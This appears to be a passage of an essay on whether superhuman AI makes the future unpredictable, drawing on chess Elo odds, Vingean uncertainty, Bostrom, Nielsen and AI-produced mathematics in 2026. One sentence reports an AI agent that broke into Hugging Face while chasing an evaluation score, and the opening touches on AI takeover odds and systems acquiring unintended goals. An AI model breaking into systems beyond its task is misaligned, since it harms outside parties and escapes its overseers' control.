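Christiano doesn't expect the leading project to keep its lead safely. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. The company would then have slowed only itself, so he wants much better security before anyone builds such a system.

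## Do machines smarter than people make the future unforeseeable?

The strictest version of the event-horizon idea holds that people cannot predict what minds greater than human would do, because only a mind as good as theirs could know. That would rule out Christiano's odds on an AI takeover. The main argument for it is that only someone who plays chess as well as Deep Blue can always predict its moves. This argument leaves out the result of the game, which people can often predict from the players' ratings.

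### Picking the winner

The Elo formula turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player who is D points ahead, the expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If D is 800, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%.

Suppose a player rated 2,200 meets one rated 1,400, and a spectator who is weak at chess can guess the stronger player's next move correctly one time in three. The spectator's chance of guessing all forty of the stronger player's moves in a forty-move game is about one in 12 quintillion. But a spectator who bets on the stronger player to win should be right at least 98 times in a hundred.

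The Elo formula gives a chess player an expected score of 76% with a lead of 200 rating points and 91% with a lead of 400. A wider gap therefore makes the winner easier to predict, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, makes the same observation about chess programs in general.

Deep Blue's match against Kasparov is a poor example of this confidence. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5, or 58%, the result the formula predicts for a rating lead of only 58 points. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but anyone who bet on Deep Blue game by game took a real risk. Predicting the winner is easy only when one side is clearly stronger and the spectator knows which side it is.

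### The same guesses about a different player

Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure of the moves but sure of the result. He explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn of a game against Deep Blue, you estimate how likely it is to make each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. In any given position, you have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

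The difference shows when a program surprises you. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought had a 2% chance, it has probably seen something good that you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the lottery has probably landed on a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner. Your guesses about the moves therefore leave out something you know about Deep Blue, which is that it picks moves because they help it win. (A perfect reasoner would have no such gap, since it could follow every line of play to the end.)

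In a simple enough game, even a superintelligence's moves would be unsurprising. It could not outplay an adult who knows noughts and crosses, because the adult already knows the best moves.

Arbital also applies the principle to machines that build other machines. An AI that designed a smarter successor could not predict the successor's exact choices, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves. It would need more general reasons to trust the design. In a FOOM, each machine would face a small event horizon, because it could not predict exactly what the next one would do.

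### When nobody knows the goal

The 99% figure depends on both players trying to win. If there is one chance in ten that the stronger player is trying to lose, and is just as good at losing, the expected score drops to about 89%. Making that player even stronger can't raise the score above 90%, because almost all of the spectator's remaining doubt is about whether the player wants to win.

Vingean uncertainty lets people predict that a superintelligence will get what it wants, but this is useful only if they know what it wants. That is the main limit of Vingean uncertainty as an answer to Vinge. In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested that people might not even know they were dealing with a mind, and might take a superhuman intelligence for just another force of nature.

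People could still infer some things about a superintelligence without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, you could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if you had no idea what the electricity was for. Similarly, you could expect a superintelligence to want a reliable supply of power, because power is useful for almost anything. But that wouldn't tell you what it would do with the power, which is the part people care about.

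Chess is also unusually constrained, because a game can end in only three ways. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. We can't be as sure what to rule out in the real world. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had the ordinary goal of scoring well on an evaluation. Someone who knew that goal might have predicted a high score without expecting a break-in at another company.

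### Goldfish and wristwatches

Vinge claimed that superhumans would be unknowable, and compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. According to Vinge, participants in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised criticised this claim most often.

Hanson thought this comparison treated understanding as a ladder, on which no creature can understand those far enough above it. People, unlike goldfish, can think in abstractions, and they have several sciences of the mind to draw on. He noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, before any useful one existed. He added that humanity isn't limited to what one person can understand, because groups already run systems that none of their members fully understands.

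Damien Sullivan made a similar argument using the theory of computation. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any calculation that a computer can. So he thought a superintelligence would differ from people in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be more like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that anything was superior to people in that way.

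Yudkowsky answered in *Singularity Analysis* that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it, since a trained dog could push the symbols around. He asked readers to imagine a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states could reproduce. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so a person could work through the process one step at a time but could never picture the whole process at once.

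He was right about the dog, but his other example works because he chose a process with no shortcuts. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet a schoolchild can predict its pressure with a one-line formula. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's thinking would have regularities like that. Even Yudkowsky said he might bet that the behaviour people could observe in such a mind would follow a few simple rules.

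Hanson's argument is enough to refute the goldfish comparison. It is weaker against the idea that some particular thoughts would be beyond human understanding, because he was mainly talking about the general nature of other minds. For example, a person can know that Deep Blue searches and compares millions of positions and still have no idea why it just moved its knight.

### Predicting from values

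Bostrom thought that people might be able to predict the distant future in some detail. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have enough power to rearrange the world according to its values, and that the people who build the first one should be able to choose those values. Predicting the future would then mainly require working out what those people will want.

Bostrom expected the list of likely values to be fairly short, and he called the futures they led to "tracks", because a world that started down one would continue to the end. If the builders wanted as much pleasure as possible, for example, matter would gradually be arranged to produce as much of it as possible. Bostrom admitted that this arrangement might be very hard to compute, and that nobody could imagine how it would feel to live in such a world. He was arguing about the outcome and did not dispute Vinge's point about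 experience.

The weak step is the one from the builders' values to the machine's. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but only if someone made a serious mistake. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that no amount of care would help. According to *Singularity Analysis*, a mind that became intelligent enough would throw out any arbitrary goal its programmers had given it, and he put an 85% chance on there being a point past which this was certain. (He later dropped this view, and came to fear a machine that kept a goal nobody had meant to give it.)

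If builders can't control a machine's values, knowing what the builders want does little to help predict the future. The machine's own values would still largely settle the outcome, so Bostrom's tracks would still exist, but people wouldn't know which one they were on. There would also be many more tracks. Bostrom saw nothing impossible about a superintelligence devoted to making as many park benches as it could. He couldn't see why anyone would choose to build one, but builders who can't control a machine's values could build one without meaning to.

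Some of his predictions depend less on particular values. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light, presumably because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. The inference about the alien cables was of the same kind. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. A good test for such forecasts, from Yudkowsky's essay, is whether you could justify them to an AI that shared none of your assumptions about how life works. The economic forecast looks shakier under this test because it assumes separate agents with conflicting goals and limited resources.

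### A reason to steer

Bostrom also objected that if people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. This objection doesn't depend on anyone being in control.

This means that nobody can consistently hold the absolute version and also give advice about how to prepare. It doesn't prove that the future is foreseeable, since the hopeless view might be true. But steering the future doesn't take much foresight. A precaution that raises people's chance of survival from 60% to 65% is well worth taking, even for someone who has no idea what else will happen.

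Nielsen used a similar standard. He called the future at least partly predictable if people have grounds to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was much more likely than not.

On this definition, a completely unpredictable future is hard even to describe. A chess position comes with a list of legal moves, so it makes sense to give each move an equal chance. The future has no such list, so even someone who claims to know nothing about it has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If the possibilities are that people survive or that they don't, equal chances put survival at 50%. Dividing survival into two cases, one where people are in charge and one where they aren't, raises it to 67%.

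### Things no mind can do

Nielsen mainly argued that physics and mathematics limit every mind, however intelligent. For example, he noted that special relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely, because they would also allow messages to the past. He also cited the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which used only basic facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can learn about the limits of future technology without waiting for new physics or knowing what the technology will be.

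The theory of computation also limits what a superintelligence could do. No ordinary computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. A superintelligence could not solve large cases either. Klainerman, writing about the AI proofs of 2026, recalls that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a certain basic logical language, whether it is provable. AI has become far better at finding proofs, but the theorem still applies to it.

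The mathematical limits are safer to rely on than the physical ones, because a new experiment can't overturn them. Nobody can completely rule out that current physics is wrong, and in 1997 Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that a superintelligence might get around the speed of light.

Limits of this kind mostly rule out outcomes. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can be sure that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one, but can't say who will win. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were arguably not the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about social, political or economic life after superintelligence. He added that people are already bad at forecasting these things.

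### A horizon that keeps moving

If forecasters have always predicted badly, the singularity may not be special. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, argued that if the singularity is a point past which people can't predict, then the stock market is a permanent singularity, and so is much of the weather. He doubted that many people in the early 1950s had foreseen life after the sexual revolution, or that many in the 1440s had imagined a society where most people could read.

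One of Szabo's readers objected that people can predict a lot about his examples. Climate scientists disagree over only a few degrees of warming, and stocks tend to rise over the long run, with occasional crashes. Szabo's examples are a good reply to anyone who thinks the future used to be clear. But they don't show that it will always be equally hard to predict, because an event could remove even the rough limits that people now rely on.

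In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler argues that the horizon will never arrive. Different things become unpredictable at different distances into the future, so there is no single line to cross. He also thinks that more data, better models and bigger computers help forecasters more than the growing complexity of what they forecast hinders them, so the point beyond which they can't see should keep moving away. He tells people who say their model of the future breaks down at the singularity that the model is at fault.

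Even if the horizon keeps moving away as people advance, the time between them and it can shrink. Suppose people can see ahead by ten years' worth of change at today's pace. If change became ten times faster, they could see only one year ahead, and at a hundred times faster, about five weeks. They would never reach the horizon, but they would have very little time to act on what they saw. This depends on whether forecasting improves as quickly as everything else speeds up, and Tyler gives no figures for either rate.

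His bigger computers raise another problem. If people can't follow how these machines make forecasts, the machines may predict further ahead than ever while people can only trust the results, like a chess spectator with a copy of Deep Blue.

### Checking, understanding and predicting

The objections are strong against the claim that people can know nothing about the future, but much weaker against Vinge's milder claim that superhuman minds would make progress in ways people find harder to understand than any past advance. Vinge fell back on this milder claim in his replies and called it "still very credible". It is compatible with knowing who will win, with Bostrom's tracks and with every limit on Nielsen's list.

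Mathematics in 2026 is a fair test of this idea, because machines there have solved problems that people had not. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it. On 6 October the company released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

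People can check an answer that they couldn't have found. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 work. Proof checkers such as Lean do something similar for long arguments. They test every step of a proof written in a formal language, so they can verify a proof that no person has read.

People still have to read the statement at the top of a formal proof to make sure the computer has proved what they meant. Klainerman cites three researchers who found discrepancies between OpenAI's written argument for Navier–Stokes and the formal version. A formal proof can be correct while the written article says something slightly different. But reading a statement is much less work than following a proof, so people could go on checking machines' mathematics long after they had stopped understanding it.

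Understanding a proof means knowing why the result is true, well enough to use the idea elsewhere. Klainerman's example is the general equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His explanation transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks the Navier–Stokes solution is closer to Abel's proof. It breaks the equations with a specially designed outside force, which the rules of the problem permit, and he says we learn little about real fluids from it.

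Klainerman complains that the October release delivered hundreds of results at once, with little explanation of the ideas behind them. AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can absorb them. This is a serious problem, but it is mostly a shortage of time, and people can cause the same problem without AI. The existing proof that black holes are stable, which Klainerman worked on, runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter proof that shows why black holes are stable.

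In at least one case, people have understood a machine's idea very well. The output of GPT-5.4 Pro, an older OpenAI model, suggested a method for studying sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Researchers seem to have overlooked this method since 1935. The mathematicians Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and several others used it to prove two conjectures from 1966 and to give a short new proof of a third result. As Hanson would have expected, people could take the idea further once they saw it, even though they hadn't found it themselves.

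Other authors may be making less effort to understand their work. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warn in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now limit authors to five submissions each and require a video in which an author explains the work. A proof checker can't replace the video, because it would accept a correct paper from someone who didn't understand it. The rules are evidence that people are skipping the work of understanding, but not that the papers are too hard for them to understand. The organisers evidently think authors can understand their papers, or they wouldn't ask for the videos.

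In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, said that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible, and Tsimerman's also covers new conjectures and definitions, which may take longer than proofs. But the Navier–Stokes announcement came less than two months later. Tsimerman was right about the direction without knowing any of the proofs, much as a chess spectator can pick the winner without foreseeing the moves.

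A clear example of Vinge's milder claim would be a machine's proof that passes the checker but that good mathematicians still can't explain after years of work, even with the machine's help. The October papers have been out for only two months, so it is too early to know whether any of them contains such a proof. People could cope with such a result most easily in mathematics, because they could at least be sure it was true. If a machine recommended an economic policy for reasons nobody could follow, no proof checker could verify them, and people would have to decide whether to try the policy.
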